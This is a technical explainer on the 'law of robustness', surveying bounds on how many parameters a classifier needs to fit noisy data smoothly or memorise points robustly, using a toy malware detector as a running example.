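The theorem is also limited because it defines L as the steepest slope anywhere. Bubeck and Sellke point out that a function can fit all the data while its average squared slope is exponentially small. The function has to be steep somewhere, but the steep region can be so small that a random input almost never lands in it. The theorem does not establish how close the steep regions are to the files that an attacker starts from, and even a steep slope between two files can leave both with wide margins, as the ramp in the toy detector did.

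### When the labels have no noise

If the features determine every label, σ² is zero, no model can have a positive fit gain, and the theorem gives no bound. It shouldn't give one, because a few parameters may be enough to fit such data smoothly. For example, if the rule 2b − 3 from the toy detector labels every file correctly and leaves a gap around its boundary, the same few parameters fit a thousand files or a billion with the same slope.

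Real datasets rarely come with a known σ². Bubeck and Sellke tentatively propose treating it as the difficult part of the problem, roughly the error rate of reasonably good models on new inputs. The proof does not support this guess about how to apply the theorem. A file whose features determine its label contributes nothing to σ², even if current models misclassify it. Bubeck and Sellke think some version of the law may hold without noise, but that proving it would require studying how training searches for a model, because the existence of a small, smooth model could no longer be ruled out.

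They also cite a 2019 result by Gao and colleagues that uses no random labels. Under this result, a class needs a complexity of order nd to robustly fit every possible labelling of every well-separated set of n points. But a class that must fit every labelling must also fit those with no pattern, as it would if coin flips set the labels. A detector has to fit only one labelling, which may be simple.

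### When the data do not spread out

The bound is proportional to nd/(cL²), where c is the constant in the definition of isoperimetry, so the effective number of features is d/c. Suppose that 99 of 100 features are constant and the last one varies evenly between 0 and 1. The function that returns the last feature has slope 1 and a standard deviation of 0.29, but isoperimetry with c = 1 and d = 100 would limit the standard deviation to about 0.1. For such data c has to grow with d, so the 99 constant features don't increase the bound.

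The condition also fixes the units. Multiplying every feature by ten divides L by ten and multiplies c by a hundred, so cL² stays the same. Without such a convention, anyone could lower L just by rescaling the inputs.

High-dimensional bell curves, spheres and cubes satisfy isoperimetry with a constant c when scaled to a size of about 1. Curved surfaces inside a larger space also satisfy it if they bend like a sphere in every direction, and for these Bubeck and Sellke prove the law with the dimension of the surface in place of d. The proof also works for any distance other than Euclidean, provided that the data satisfy isoperimetry for that distance, which may be hard to establish.

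Data that fall into clusters are allowed too, as long as each cluster satisfies the condition. A smooth function can have a different average in each cluster, so the proof handles the clusters separately and needs more examples as the number of clusters grows. In the extreme case, if each example had its own tight cluster at a position known in advance, a model could fit all the labels with one number per cluster, or about n parameters. The formal theorem requires 10,000 × k × log(8k/δ) to be at most n × tau², where k is the number of clusters and δ is the allowed chance of failure. At δ = 0.05 and tau = 1, 100,000 examples are enough for one cluster but not for two, which need about 115,000. A more careful proof could probably improve this constant, as with the others.

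Without the isoperimetry assumption, the bound loses the factor d. *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry* (Wu, Huang and Zhang, 2022) proves a law for arbitrary data in a bounded region. For models with p parameters, it requires L to be at least of order tau × √(n/p).

### When the parameters can be arbitrarily large

The theorem is false without the limit on the size of the parameters. A single real number has infinitely many digits, so it can hold as much information as any number of parameters. Bubeck and Sellke describe a model with one parameter a and a numbered list of functions, dense enough to approximate every smooth one. Setting a = 17 selects function number 17. This model can fit any dataset smoothly with p = 1, because a can be as large as needed to select a function that fits.

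They also build a version that is formally a three-layer neural network with one parameter. The parameter ranges up to 2^(2^d), and the network's slope is at most of order d^1.5. For any n up to 2^d/100, with high probability, some value of the parameter correctly labels at least three quarters of n random points. For large n, that slope is far below the √(nd) that the law would require for a model with one parameter. The example is artificial because it uses an activation function that nobody knows how to write down. It also wouldn't work on ordinary hardware, since a 32-bit parameter could select at most about 4.3 billion functions.

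Two-layer ReLU networks are an exception, and Shmalo's proof shows why. The score of such a network is a surface made of flat pieces that meet along straight folds. At a typical point on one fold, no other fold can cancel it, so the slope changes there by the fold's full strength. A slope that is at most L everywhere can change by at most 2L, so limiting the slope also limits the effective weights, even if the original weights are huge and mostly cancel out. Shmalo builds the grid from these effective weights. The argument does not work for smooth activation functions, because two enormous weights of opposite sign can produce a gentle function without leaving a fold.

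For deeper networks, the logarithm in the proof grows with the number of layers D, and the bound weakens to p ≥ nd/(D × L²), up to other logarithms. Bubeck and Sellke doubt that deep networks really need fewer parameters than wide ones, although this bound would allow ten layers to cut the requirement to a tenth. The dependence on D nearly vanishes if the product of the layers' individual slopes is at most a power of n and d, and they know of no example in which depth gives the saving.

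### Distillation and pruning

Training a large robust model and then distilling it into a small one does not get around the bound. Distillation trains a small network to match the scores of a large one, which often produces a better small network than training on the original labels. But the result is still one of the N small networks that the union bound has already counted. If none of them fits the noise smoothly, distillation cannot produce one that does.

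Pruning deletes most of a large network's parameters and keeps s of them. The choice of which parameters to keep adds information beyond their values, but Bubeck and Sellke's theorem still applies. There are at most p^s ways to choose s parameters out of p, so the choice adds at most s × log p to log N. For a network with a billion parameters, log p is 20.7. If each surviving parameter would otherwise add 20 to log N, it now adds up to about 41, and the minimum size falls by about half. Starting from a much larger network hardly changes this, because squaring p only doubles log p.

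### Stopping at the noise level

The bound applies only to models that fit the training data better than the noise level, so a small model can avoid it by not fitting the noise. Suppose again that 1,000 of 100,000 files have the wrong label. A model that gives the right answer for every file, including the mislabelled ones, has a training error of about 0.04, which equals σ². The fit gain is therefore zero, and the theorem sets no minimum size. If training continues until the error is zero, the model has to learn 1,000 wrong answers, each surrounded by a region where the opposite answer is right, and the bound applies in full.

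Early stopping ends training before this happens. Bubeck and Sellke mention it as a possible way to avoid large models, and they cite 2020 experiments by Rice, Wong and Kolter as confirming that it helps in practice. It is a drawback only if someone wants the model to learn the wrong labels, which is hard to imagine for a malware detector.

But stopping early does not make a model robust. The best guess g(x) may itself be steep or complicated, and then a small smooth model can't represent it even on clean data. Nobody knows σ² exactly, so engineers decide when to stop by watching the error on files kept out of training. A model may also learn some of the wrong labels before it has learned all of the right ones. Its average training error can then still be above σ², so the theorem doesn't apply, even though its score is already steep around the files it has memorised.

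## The same law for other data, losses and yes-or-no classifiers

Bubeck and Sellke's theorem bounds the slope of a score, but a detector's verdict jumps from benign to malicious at the boundary and has no finite slope there. The score's slope alone can't measure the verdict's robustness either, because rescaling the score changes its slope without changing how far inputs are from the boundary. A law for verdicts therefore needs a different measure of robustness.

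Von Berg and colleagues' version of the law replaces the slope with the average margin, S, which is the average Euclidean distance from a random input to the nearest input that the classifier labels differently. S is unrelated to the separation, s, which depends only on the data. Rescaling the score doesn't change S. But S doesn't depend on whether the labels are right, and a classifier that labels almost everything benign can have a very large S, so the law must combine S with a condition on the training error.

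### An average margin in place of the slope

The main theorem concerns a family of N classifiers that all have an average margin above S. Suppose we give the n training files coin-flip labels and pick the classifier in the family that matches them best. The family's Rademacher complexity is, roughly, how far that classifier's matches outnumber its mismatches, as a share of n and averaged over the coin flips. Provided that log N is at least n, it is at most a constant times the largest of three numbers:

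- 1/√n
- (1/S) × √(c × log N/(nd))
- 2 × exp(−dS²/(8c))

The proof turns each classifier back into a smooth score. An input's distance to the boundary has a slope of at most 1, so by isoperimetry it is close to its average, S, for almost every input. The chance that an input lies within S/2 of the boundary is at most the third number in the list, which is about 7 in a million for d = 10,000, S = 0.1 and c = 1. We can therefore replace the jump at the boundary with a straight ramp that reaches −1 and +1 at a distance of S/2 on either side. This score has a slope of at most 2/S and agrees with the classifier on nearly all inputs, so the original argument applies to it. Substituting L = 2/S into nd/L² gives nd × S²/4.

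The corollary about model size counts errors instead of squaring them. Let R* be the lowest error rate on new inputs that any classifier in the family achieves. The fit gain, tau, is now the amount by which a classifier's training error rate falls below R*. With high probability, every classifier in the family with a fit gain of at least tau has

S < max{ (3K/tau) × √(c × log N/(nd)), √((8c/d) × log(6K/tau)) },

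where K is an unspecified constant. If S exceeds the second term, we can write p for log N and solve for it:

p > tau²/(9K²c) × nd × S².

The minimum size is therefore of order nd × S² × tau², which grows with the margin. Suppose a classifier exactly fits 100,000 files with 10,000 features each and coin-flip labels. R* and tau are then both 0.5. Without the constants, the formula gives 2.5 million parameters for an average margin of 0.1 and 10 million for 0.2. If K were 1, the corollary would apply to average margins above about 0.045. With only 100 features, it would apply only to those above 0.45, which is very wide for inputs of length 1. The result is therefore mainly useful in high dimensions.

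The corollary is slightly broader than Bubeck and Sellke's theorem because R* can be positive even without label noise, as long as no classifier in the family is perfect. Suppose the best classifier mislabels 2 per cent of new files and another fits the training set exactly, so tau is 0.02. For a million files with 10,000 features each and an average margin of 0.2, nd × S² × tau² is only 160,000. That is less than one parameter per file, so the bound requires no more parameters than plain fitting already does. Larger families also tend to have a lower R*, and the corollary no longer applies once a family contains a perfect classifier.

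### What the corollary assumes

The inputs must be bounded and satisfy isoperimetry, and there must be enough of them. For a fit gain of 0.01 and 95 per cent confidence, one of the conditions alone requires about 295,000 examples. The region that a classifier labels malicious must include its own boundary. The input space must be connected, which means a path inside it joins any two inputs. A space containing only lists of zeros and ones is not connected.

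Without the last two conditions, von Berg and colleagues prove a weaker bound on the Rademacher complexity. Solving it for p gives n√d × S × tau, up to constants. For the 100,000 files above and an average margin of 0.2, that is 1 million parameters instead of 10 million.

The family must also be finite. Bubeck and Sellke could handle continuous parameters with a grid because a small change in the parameters changed the score only slightly. But such a change can flip almost every label. The scores 0.005 × tanh(x) and −0.005 × tanh(x) have parameters only 0.01 apart, yet they give opposite labels to every input except zero. For continuous parameters, von Berg and colleagues therefore use a different measure, the average absolute score divided by L, which is also unaffected by rescaling.

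This measure never exceeds S, but it can be much smaller. On the two files of the toy detector, the rule 3a + 4b − 10 has an average absolute score of 2 and a slope of 5, so its ratio is 0.4, which is also its average margin. The ramp has a ratio of only 0.01, although its average margin is 0.5. Showing that small networks have a small ratio therefore leaves the same gap as before. The finite version avoids this problem. It covers any model whose p parameters each use 32 bits, since log N is then at most 22.2p. It also allows scores that jump, as they do in networks with rounded weights.

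### Average margins in trained networks

Von Berg and colleagues also measured how S changes with network size. They trained fully connected networks with four or eight hidden layers, between 128 and 2,048 units wide, on MNIST and CIFAR-10. On CIFAR-10 they also trained convolutional networks with widths from 128 to 1,024, which apply the same small filters across the whole image. Some of the MNIST networks used units with a step function, so the score itself jumped. They trained each network until it labelled at least 99 per cent of the training images correctly, and ran the whole experiment with five random seeds.

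To estimate an image's margin, they attacked it with several methods at Euclidean budgets from 0.01 to 2 and recorded the smallest change that altered the label. The attacks succeeded on more than 90 per cent of images. When every attack on an image failed, they recorded a margin of 2, which understates S, mostly for the largest networks. Successful attacks can overstate S, because stronger attacks might have found smaller changes that altered the label.

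S rose with width in most of the set-ups, then levelled off in the eight-layer networks on CIFAR-10. The widest of these has about 36 million parameters, while nd for CIFAR-10 is about 154 million. The theorem allows this because tau² and the constants reduce the required size, but the result doesn't test whether size has to grow like nd × S². Von Berg and colleagues suggest that S levels off because even the best classifier has a finite average margin, and widening that margin further would reduce accuracy. These networks classified only about half of the test images correctly.

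The eight-layer networks on MNIST were an exception, because S at first fell as width increased from 128. The narrow networks had needed up to seven passes through the training data to reach 99 per cent, and the widest only two. Further training tends to widen margins even after the labels are right, which gave the narrow networks an advantage. When every network trained for seven passes, S rose with width across the whole range. Within this range, training time can evidently matter as much as size, so comparisons between differently trained models are unreliable.

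A last experiment used artificial data with 784 features, each following a bell curve, and a linear rule for the labels. When the constant c in the isoperimetry condition was around 1, S rose with width and then levelled off. With more widely spread data, and so a larger c, S fluctuated and eventually fell in the widest networks. This suggests that the benefit of size depends on the distribution, but von Berg and colleagues say that confirming the result would take more widths and more complex data.

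### Arbitrary data

*A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry* proves a law for arbitrary bounded data, which loses the factor d at one step of the proof. In a region of diameter D, a function with slope L can vary by at most LD. This alone implies that the chance of the function differing from its average by t or more is at most 2 × exp(−t²/(2D²L²)). The exponent no longer contains d, so the minimum size is only of order tau² × n/L². For 100,000 files, coin-flip labels, an exact fit and a slope of 1, that is 100,000 parameters, ignoring constants, compared with 10 million under isoperimetry with 100 features.

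The smaller number is about right for some data, as the earlier case of tight clusters at known positions suggests. With a million such positions, all at least 1 apart, a model can fit almost any set of 100,000 noisy labels with a slope of 2 and ten parameters per file, however many features there are. The paper argues that its bound is tight by citing a two-layer network of Bubeck, Li and Nagaraj, but it appears to count each neuron as one parameter, when each has about d parameters.

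The paper concludes that roughly one parameter per example may be enough for a smooth fit, and notes that models with a million parameters can robustly fit the 50,000 images of CIFAR-10. A weaker lower bound can't show that this many parameters is enough in general, because the stronger bound still holds on isoperimetric data. The CIFAR-10 example doesn't show which bound applies, because few of the dataset's labels are wrong and nobody has measured the exact slope of those models.

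The paper's second bound applies to every function, however many parameters it has. A model that fits the noise has a slope of at least order tau × n^(1/d). This is because neighbours are about n^(−1/d) apart when n points fill a d-dimensional region, and a score that switches between −1 and +1 over that distance must be steep. With a million points, n^(1/d) is 100 for three features but only 1.15 for 100 features. The theorem's explicit constants are also very loose. For a million examples, three features and an exact fit to coin-flip labels, they reduce the guaranteed slope from 100 to about 0.06.

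According to the paper, people with very large datasets might therefore gain robustness by using fewer examples or by adding features that spread the data out. That advice makes sense only for a model that has to fit the noise. A detector can avoid the problem without discarding any files by stopping training when its error reaches the noise level. Adding features that only push the training points apart would make wrong labels easier to memorise without helping the detector recognise new malware.

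### When a larger model is no smoother

A model that is large enough under these bounds is not necessarily smooth. Bombari, Kiyani and Mondelli (2023) found in *Beyond the Universal Law of Robustness* that some types of model never are. They measured sensitivity, which is the slope of the score at a new input multiplied by that input's length, so that the result doesn't depend on the input's units. They call a model robust if its sensitivity stays bounded as n and d grow.

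The first type of model Bombari and colleagues studied is the random-features model, a two-layer network whose first layer keeps its random starting weights, so training adjusts only the k output weights. They proved that its sensitivity is at least of order n^(1/6), no matter how far k exceeds nd. Ignoring constants, that is 10 for a million examples and 20 for 64 million. As in the original law, the difficulty comes from fitting label noise. The theorem assumes isoperimetry and many more neurons than examples or input features. It also requires n to be well below d^1.5, so a million examples would need far more than 10,000 input features.

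The theorem depends on the activation function, the fixed function that each neuron applies. It covers functions whose average slope is non-zero when the input follows a bell curve, such as tanh. It does not cover even functions, which give x and −x the same value, because their average slope is zero. One way to understand the limit is that extra random neurons eventually add little new, so the trained function settles into a fixed shape. If that shape is steep, more neurons will not flatten it.

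The second type is the neural tangent kernel model, which approximates a two-layer network whose first-layer weights move only slightly during training. For even activation functions, Bombari and colleagues proved that its sensitivity is at most of order √(nd/p), up to a logarithmic factor, which matches Bubeck and Sellke's lower bound. Their result holds for the parameters that gradient descent finds, whereas the construction with a bump at each training point showed only that suitable parameters exist. But the proof requires the number of neurons to be at least of order n and at most of order d, so it covers only datasets with at least about as many features as examples. That would be unusual for a large malware collection.

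Their experiments agreed with both theorems. On artificial data with 1,000 features and 400 to 1,600 examples, the sensitivity of random-feature models levelled off as k grew with tanh, but kept falling with x². For the neural tangent kernel models, sensitivity with tanh levelled off at about ten times the value for x². The difference was still visible on pairs of classes from MNIST and CIFAR-10.

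### Learners with limited computing power

A small robust model may exist but be too hard to find. Garg, Jha and colleagues construct learning tasks where this happens in *Overparameterization from Computational Constraints* (2022). In the simplest one, a hidden string P of zeros and ones picks out some of an input's bits, and the label indicates whether the number of ones among them is odd or even. If P is truly random, a model must store about as many bits as P contains to do much better than chance.

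Suppose a pseudorandom generator produces P from a short seed. A learner with unlimited time can find the seed by trying every possibility, then store only the seed. A learner limited to polynomial time can't tell P from a random string, so it has to store all of P. For robust learning, Garg and colleagues hide the input behind a second pseudorandom string, Q, which can be much longer than P. A model that knows Q can remove it and then correct the attacker's changes with an error-correcting code. To a model without Q, the altered input looks completely random.

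The gaps in parameter count can be as large as any chosen power. In one example, a learner with unlimited computing power needs about λ parameters for robust learning, where λ is the length of the seed. A polynomial-time learner needs about λ^5 for ordinary learning and λ^10 for robust learning. These results don't depend on label noise, so limited computing power can force a robust model to be large where Bubeck and Sellke's theorem gives no bound.

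Limiting the attacker's computing power can instead reduce the model size needed for robustness. Garg and colleagues describe another task where each input includes a digital signature of its label. A polynomial-time attacker can't forge the signature, so a model with a constant number of parameters is enough. Robustness against an unlimited attacker, who can forge it, requires a large model.

Both results assume that one-way functions, which are easy to compute but hard to invert, exist. Most cryptographers believe they do, but nobody has proved it. The tasks are also artificial, and Garg and colleagues say it is an open question whether anything similar happens in real problems.

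### Other losses and errors on new data

Bubeck and Sellke measured training error as the squared difference between score and label, but classifiers usually train on other losses. *A direct proof of a unified law of robustness for Bregman divergence* (Das, Batra and Srivastava, 2024) extends the law to Bregman divergences, a broad class of losses that includes squared error and common classification losses. A Bregman divergence is the gap between a convex function and its tangent line.

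The extension works because the best prediction is the same under every Bregman divergence. If 30 per cent of the files with a given set of features are malicious, that prediction is 0.3. This lets the proof separate the noise from the rest of the error without expanding a square. The proof also covers classifiers with several outputs, such as a detector that names the malware family. The loss must itself have a limited slope, which rules out the ordinary logarithmic loss unless the predicted probabilities stay away from 0 and 1.

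The law is about fitting the training set, but a detector's users care about attacks on new files. More, Das and colleagues (2026), in *Does Order Matter*, connect the two through the robust error, which is the average squared error when the attacker makes the worst change within the budget r. On new data it can't be lower than the noise level, σ². On the training set it is at most (√(σ² − tau) + Lr)², because a change of length r moves the score by at most Lr. The robust error on new data therefore exceeds the one on the training set by at least

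σ² − (√(σ² − tau) + Lr)².

If 1 per cent of the labels are wrong and the model fits them all, σ² and τ are both about 0.04. With L = 1 and r = 0.1, the robust error on new data is at least 0.03 higher than on the training set. A model that memorises noise smoothly will therefore look more robust on its training files than it is on new ones.

More and colleagues also bound how steep such a model must be. For the whole class of functions with slope at most L, the bound is again of order n^(1/d). For functions with a small robust error, the bound also depends on r, and for a fixed budget it stops growing as n increases. In the example above, it would approach a slope of 2. The n^(1/d) bound still applies to these functions, because they also belong to the larger class, and the new bound never exceeds it by more than a constant factor. More and colleagues nevertheless interpret the new bound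 as a change in how the slope scales. Neither bound involves the number of parameters p, which they note enters only under further assumptions, such as isoperimetry.

The table compares the versions, leaving out constants and logarithms. In its formulas, 1/L is the margin that a slope of L guarantees.

| Version | Main assumptions | Dependence on n, d and margin |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Bubeck and Sellke | Isoperimetry, noisy labels, squared error, parameters of limited size | p at least (tau²/σ²) × nd/L² |
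| *A direct proof of a unified law of robustness for Bregman divergence* | As above, but for any Bregman divergence with limited slope | p at least of order nd/L², with a factor that depends on the loss |
| von Berg and colleagues, finite family | Isoperimetry, connected input space, training error rate below R* | p at least tau² × nd × S² |
| von Berg and colleagues, continuous parameters | Isoperimetry, scores that change smoothly with inputs and parameters | As above, with the average absolute score divided by L in place of S |
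| *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry*, first bound | Any bounded data, noisy labels, parameters of limited size | p at least tau² × n/L² |
| *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry*, second bound | Any bounded data, noisy labels | L at least tau × n^(1/d), for every p |
| Bombari and colleagues, random features | Isoperimetry, noisy labels, non-even activation such as tanh, n well below d^1.5 | Sensitivity at least n^(1/6), for every p much larger than n and d |
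| Bombari and colleagues, neural tangent kernel | Isoperimetry, even activation, d at least of order n | Sensitivity at most √(nd/p), so p of order nd is enough |
| More and colleagues, small robust error | Any bounded data, noisy labels, squared error | L at least (σ − √(σ² − tau))/r as n grows, for every p |

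## How wide a network must be to memorise data robustly

Nearly all of these laws depend on label noise, and many also assume isoperimetry. Robust memorisation needs neither. The question is how large a network must be so that, for any n points with d features and any labels, some setting of its parameters robustly memorises them. Kim and colleagues study this question for ReLU networks in terms of the ratio rho = r/s. Distances are Euclidean unless stated otherwise.

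Vardi, Yehudai and Shamir (2021) proved in *On the Optimal Memorization Power of ReLU Neural Networks* that a network can memorise n points with about √n parameters, up to logarithmic factors, if there is no attacker and the points are not too close together. For 60,000 points, that is about 245 parameters. The classical figure of about n parameters assumes ordinary precision, but each of these 245 parameters needs about 245 bits, so together they hold about 60,000 bits, one for each label. With 32-bit parameters, a network would need at least 1,875 of them to produce every possible labelling of 60,000 points.

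The √n network also has to be very deep. With at most D layers, the network built by Vardi and colleagues needs about n/D parameters, or 6,000 for ten layers. *Memorization capacity of deep ReLU neural networks characterized by width and depth* (2026) notes that much of this literature counts only parameters or neurons. For robust memorisation, the network's shape also matters because the first layer must have a minimum width.

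### Why a narrow first layer fails

Kim and colleagues use a single hard dataset to prove that the first hidden layer must have at least rho² × min(n − 1, d) units. The proof is simplest when n = d + 1.

Suppose a dataset has one benign file at the origin, where every feature is zero, and d malicious files, e_1 to e_d, where e_i has feature i equal to 1 and all others equal to zero. Each malicious file is at distance 1 from the benign file, so s = 1/2 and r = rho/2.

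Suppose the first layer has m units. Each unit computes a weighted sum of the d features, so the layer reduces them to m numbers. If two inputs produce the same m numbers, the network must give them the same label. The null space of the layer is the set of changes to an input that leave all m numbers unchanged. An attack therefore succeeds if it can alter a malicious file and a benign file so that the difference between them lies in the null space, because the network then mislabels one of them.

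The difference between e_j and the origin is e_j. The attacker can move each file by up to r, so this difference can change by up to 2r, which equals rho. A robust network therefore needs every e_j to be at least rho away from the null space.

These d distances cannot all be large if m is small. The squared distance from e_j to the null space is the squared length of e_j's projection onto the space that the m weight vectors span. That space has a basis of at most m perpendicular vectors of length 1. The squared length of the projection is the sum of the squares of their j-th entries. Adding this up over all j gives the sum of all the squared entries, which is simply the number of basis vectors. Hence

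d × rho² ≤ sum of the squared distances ≤ m.

With three features and a single unit whose weights are 1, 1 and −1, each squared distance is 1/3, so each distance is 0.577. The unit's weighted sum is 1 for the first malicious file and 0 for the benign one. Moving each file by 0.289 brings both sums to 0.5, so the network fails once r reaches 0.289, or rho reaches 0.577.

For n below d + 1, the same argument with n − 1 malicious files gives rho² × (n − 1). For larger n, Kim and colleagues place the extra malicious files at distances 2, 3, 4 and so on along the first axis, which leaves the separation unchanged. The proof does not rely on any property of ReLU or the later layers, so adding layers cannot make up for a first layer that is too narrow.

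The MNIST training set has 60,000 images with 784 pixels each. For the worst-case dataset of that size, the first layer needs at least 8 units at rho = 0.1, 196 at rho = 0.5 and 636 at rho = 0.9. Each unit has 784 weights and a bias, so the network needs at least 6,280, 153,860 and 499,260 parameters respectively. These bounds contain no unspecified constants, unlike the minimum sizes from Bubeck and Sellke's theorem.

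The requirement is stricter if the budget limits the largest change to any single feature. Yu, Gao and Zhang (2024), in *Optimal Robust Memorization with ReLU Neural Networks*, proved that with more than d points, some dataset and some budget below the separation require a width of at least d. Kim and colleagues extended this to every rho above 1/2. Any nonzero vector in the null space can be scaled so that its largest entry is 1/2, and it then differs from the matching e_j by at most 1/2 in every feature. If rho is above 1/2, the null space must therefore contain only the zero vector, which requires at least d units. With 784 features, the minimum is 784 units and 615,440 parameters, whether rho is 0.51 or 0.9.

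### Counting the labellings

Older lower bounds come from a counting argument. A class of classifiers shatters a set of points if, for every possible labelling of those points, it contains a classifier that produces that labelling. The VC dimension of the class is the size of the largest set it shatters. Linear classifiers with two features have VC dimension 3. For example, if the opposite corners of a square share a label and adjacent corners don't, no straight line separates the two labels.

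Goldberg and Jerrum proved in 1995 that the VC dimension of networks with p parameters is at most of order p². A class that can memorise any n points with any labels has a VC dimension of at least n, so p must be at least of order √n. Therefore, nobody can improve on Vardi and colleagues' network by more than logarithmic factors. The argument also works for parameters with unlimited precision, where counting the models is impossible.

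Robustness raises the bound because a network that robustly classifies a training point must give the same label to everything within radius r of it. In *Convergence of Adversarial Training in Overparametrized Neural Networks* (2019), Gao, Cai and colleagues used this to show that a class able to robustly memorise any n points must shatter about nd/2 points. They arrange these points in n/2 tight, widely separated clusters of d points each. Within a cluster, each point lies a tiny distance from the centre along a different axis. For any labelling of the cluster, some flat boundary through the centre separates the malicious points from the benign ones. A ball of radius r on one side of the boundary can then contain all the malicious points, and another on the other side all the benign ones. A network that robustly memorises the two ball centres therefore labels all d points correctly. With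 two ball centres per cluster, n training points fix the labels of all nd/2 points.

Since the VC dimension is at most of order p², p must be at least of order √(nd). *Why Robust Generalization in Deep Learning is Difficult* (Li, Jin and colleagues, 2022) states this bound for ReLU networks. For 60,000 points with 784 features, the bound is about 6,900, compared with 245 without an attacker.

However, the two balls in each cluster must almost touch, so this proof needs a budget very close to the separation. Kim and colleagues work out how many labels a pair of training points can fix at smaller budgets. Suppose we want to fix the labels of (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1) as malicious, benign and malicious. We can train on a malicious file at (1, −1, 1) and a benign file at (−1, 1, −1). They are 2√3 apart, so s = √3, and each of the three points is √2 from the training file that shares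 its label. A budget of r = √2, or rho = 0.816, is therefore enough to fix all three labels. For any other labelling, we flip the signs of the training files' entries to match.

With k points instead of three, the same construction needs rho = √(1 − 1/k). At a given rho, a pair of training points can therefore fix 1/(1 − rho²) labels, rounded down, which is 1 label at rho = 0.5, 5 at 0.9 and 50 at 0.99. With n/2 pairs, the VC dimension is at least of order n/(1 − rho²), so p must be at least of order √(n/(1 − rho²)). This proof gives the full √(nd) only when rho is at least 0.9994, the value needed to fix all 784 labels.

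Ignoring constants, the new counting bound for 60,000 points with 784 features is about 246 parameters at rho = 0.1, 283 at 0.5 and 562 at 0.9. The width bound is far higher in all three cases. The counting bound exceeds it only when there are vastly more points than features. With 100 features and rho = 0.9, this happens at about 13 million points.

The width bound gives such large parameter counts because Kim and colleagues count weights that are zero. A simple network can robustly classify their worst-case dataset. Unit j of its first layer computes ReLU(x_j − 1/2), where x_j is the j-th feature, and the network adds up the results and classifies a file as malicious if the sum is above zero. An altered benign file never has a feature above 1/2, and an altered malicious file always has one, so this network is robust for every rho below 1. With 784 features it has 616,225 parameters, but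 only 2,352 are nonzero.

If only nonzero parameters count, Kim and colleagues cannot derive a parameter bound from the width bound, and only the counting bound remains. A convolutional first layer can also be wide without having many parameters, because it reuses a few weights at many positions.

### Networks that are large enough

Kim and colleagues also construct networks that robustly memorise any dataset. The table omits constants and logarithmic factors and uses the same example of 60,000 points with 784 features.

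| Range of rho | Parameters that are enough | Example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Up to 1/(5n√d) | √n + d | About 1,000, for rho up to 0.00000012 |
| From there to 1/(5√d) | n × d^(1/4) × √rho + d, with rare errors | About 11,000 at rho = 0.001 |
| From there to 1 | n × d² × rho⁴ + d | 3.7 million at rho = 0.1, 2.3 billion at 0.5, 24 billion at 0.9 |

In the first range, robustness costs no extra parameters beyond logarithmic factors. The construction has four steps:

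- The first layer projects the points onto m perpendicular directions, where m is of order log n. The attacker's changes get no longer, but the distances between points may shrink by a factor of about √(m/d). This is the same loss that random projection caused for linear rules.
- The network rescales the result until differently labelled points are at least √m apart, and divides the space into cells with sides of length 1. The diagonal of a cell is √m, so no cell contains both labels.
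- It shifts the grid so that no point is within 1/(3n) of a cell wall. In each coordinate, one point rules out a share of 2/(3n) of the possible shifts. All n points together rule out at most two thirds, so a suitable shift always exists. Each point's ball of possible alterations then fits inside one cell if its radius is below 1/(3n).
- It numbers the cells and uses Vardi and colleagues' network to look up the label for each number.

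The first step explains the √d in the limit on rho, and the third explains the n. For 60,000 points the limit is about one eight-millionth of the separation. Kim and colleagues can prove only up to this limit that memorising data robustly needs no larger a network than memorising it without robustness. The true range may be much wider, because their lower bound stays at about √n + d until rho reaches roughly 1/√d, or 0.036 here.

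In the middle range, no single shift of the grid suits every point, so the network memorises the points in groups, with a different shift for each group. A ReLU network's output is continuous and cannot jump at a cell wall, so it may be wrong in thin strips along the walls. Kim and colleagues can make these strips an arbitrarily small share of each ball. A random change would then almost never land in a strip, but an attacker would look for one, so the result does not protect against the worst change within the budget. Adding units with a step function removes the errors. By Kim and colleagues' count, an earlier ReLU construction also covers this range without errors, using about n + d parameters, or roughly 61,000 in the example.

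In the last range, the balls overlap unless the first layer keeps more dimensions, so the network projects onto a number of dimensions proportional to rho² × d. About n layers of that width have n × (rho² × d)² parameters, the formula in the table.

When there are more points than features, both bounds on the width are of order rho² × d, so the necessary width is known up to logarithmic factors. The necessary number of parameters is much less certain. The lower bound includes only the first layer's parameters, while the construction has about n layers, so the two parameter counts differ by a factor of about n × rho². In the example, this factor is 600 at rho = 0.1, 15,000 at 0.5 and nearly 50,000 at 0.9.

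According to the abstract of the conference version, Kim and colleagues' bounds match for every rho, up to logarithmic factors, when the data has at least about as many features as points. The lower bound is then of order rho² × nd + d. Bubeck and Sellke's bound has the same form, r² × nd, when the slope has to guarantee a budget of r.

Two other constructions use far fewer parameters at large budgets, counting only nonzero ones. The construction by Li and colleagues needs about nd, up to logarithmic factors, but works only for rho below 1/2. The one by Yu and colleagues works for every rho below 1 when the budget limits the largest change to any one input coordinate. They number the labels from 1 upwards and build one function for each training point. The function equals the point's label inside the box of allowed changes around that point, is lower outside it, and is at most zero in the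 boxes of points with other labels. The network keeps a running maximum of these functions, which is the correct label in every box. For the example, the network has 565 million nonzero parameters in 120,001 layers. Some of its weights grow without limit as the budget approaches the separation.

### The logarithmic bound

*Logarithmic Width Suffices for Robust Memorization* (Egosi, Yehudai and Shamir, 2025) concludes that a width logarithmic in n is both necessary and sufficient. This is compatible with the requirement of rho² × d units, which can be in the hundreds, because the two results apply to different ranges of rho.

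Egosi and colleagues divide the budget by the full distance between classes instead of half of it, so their ratio is rho/2. In terms of rho, they prove that a width of k, from 7 up to d + 5, is enough for any dataset if

rho ≤ n^(−2/(k − 6)) / (4√(e × d)),

where e is 2.718. For 60,000 points with 784 features and rho = 0.001, the smallest such width is 20. But the right-hand side is always below 0.0054, so above that value this theorem guarantees nothing for any k. Below it, rho² × d is less than 0.03, and Kim and colleagues' bound requires only a single unit.

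In a remark, Egosi and colleagues improve the limit on rho by a factor of √(k − 6). With this improvement, a width of order rho² × d is enough once k is several times log n, which agrees with Kim and colleagues' result. Egosi and colleagues also show that a width of d + 6 is enough for every rho below 1. The necessary width for the worst-case dataset in the example at rho = 0.9 is therefore between 636 and 790.

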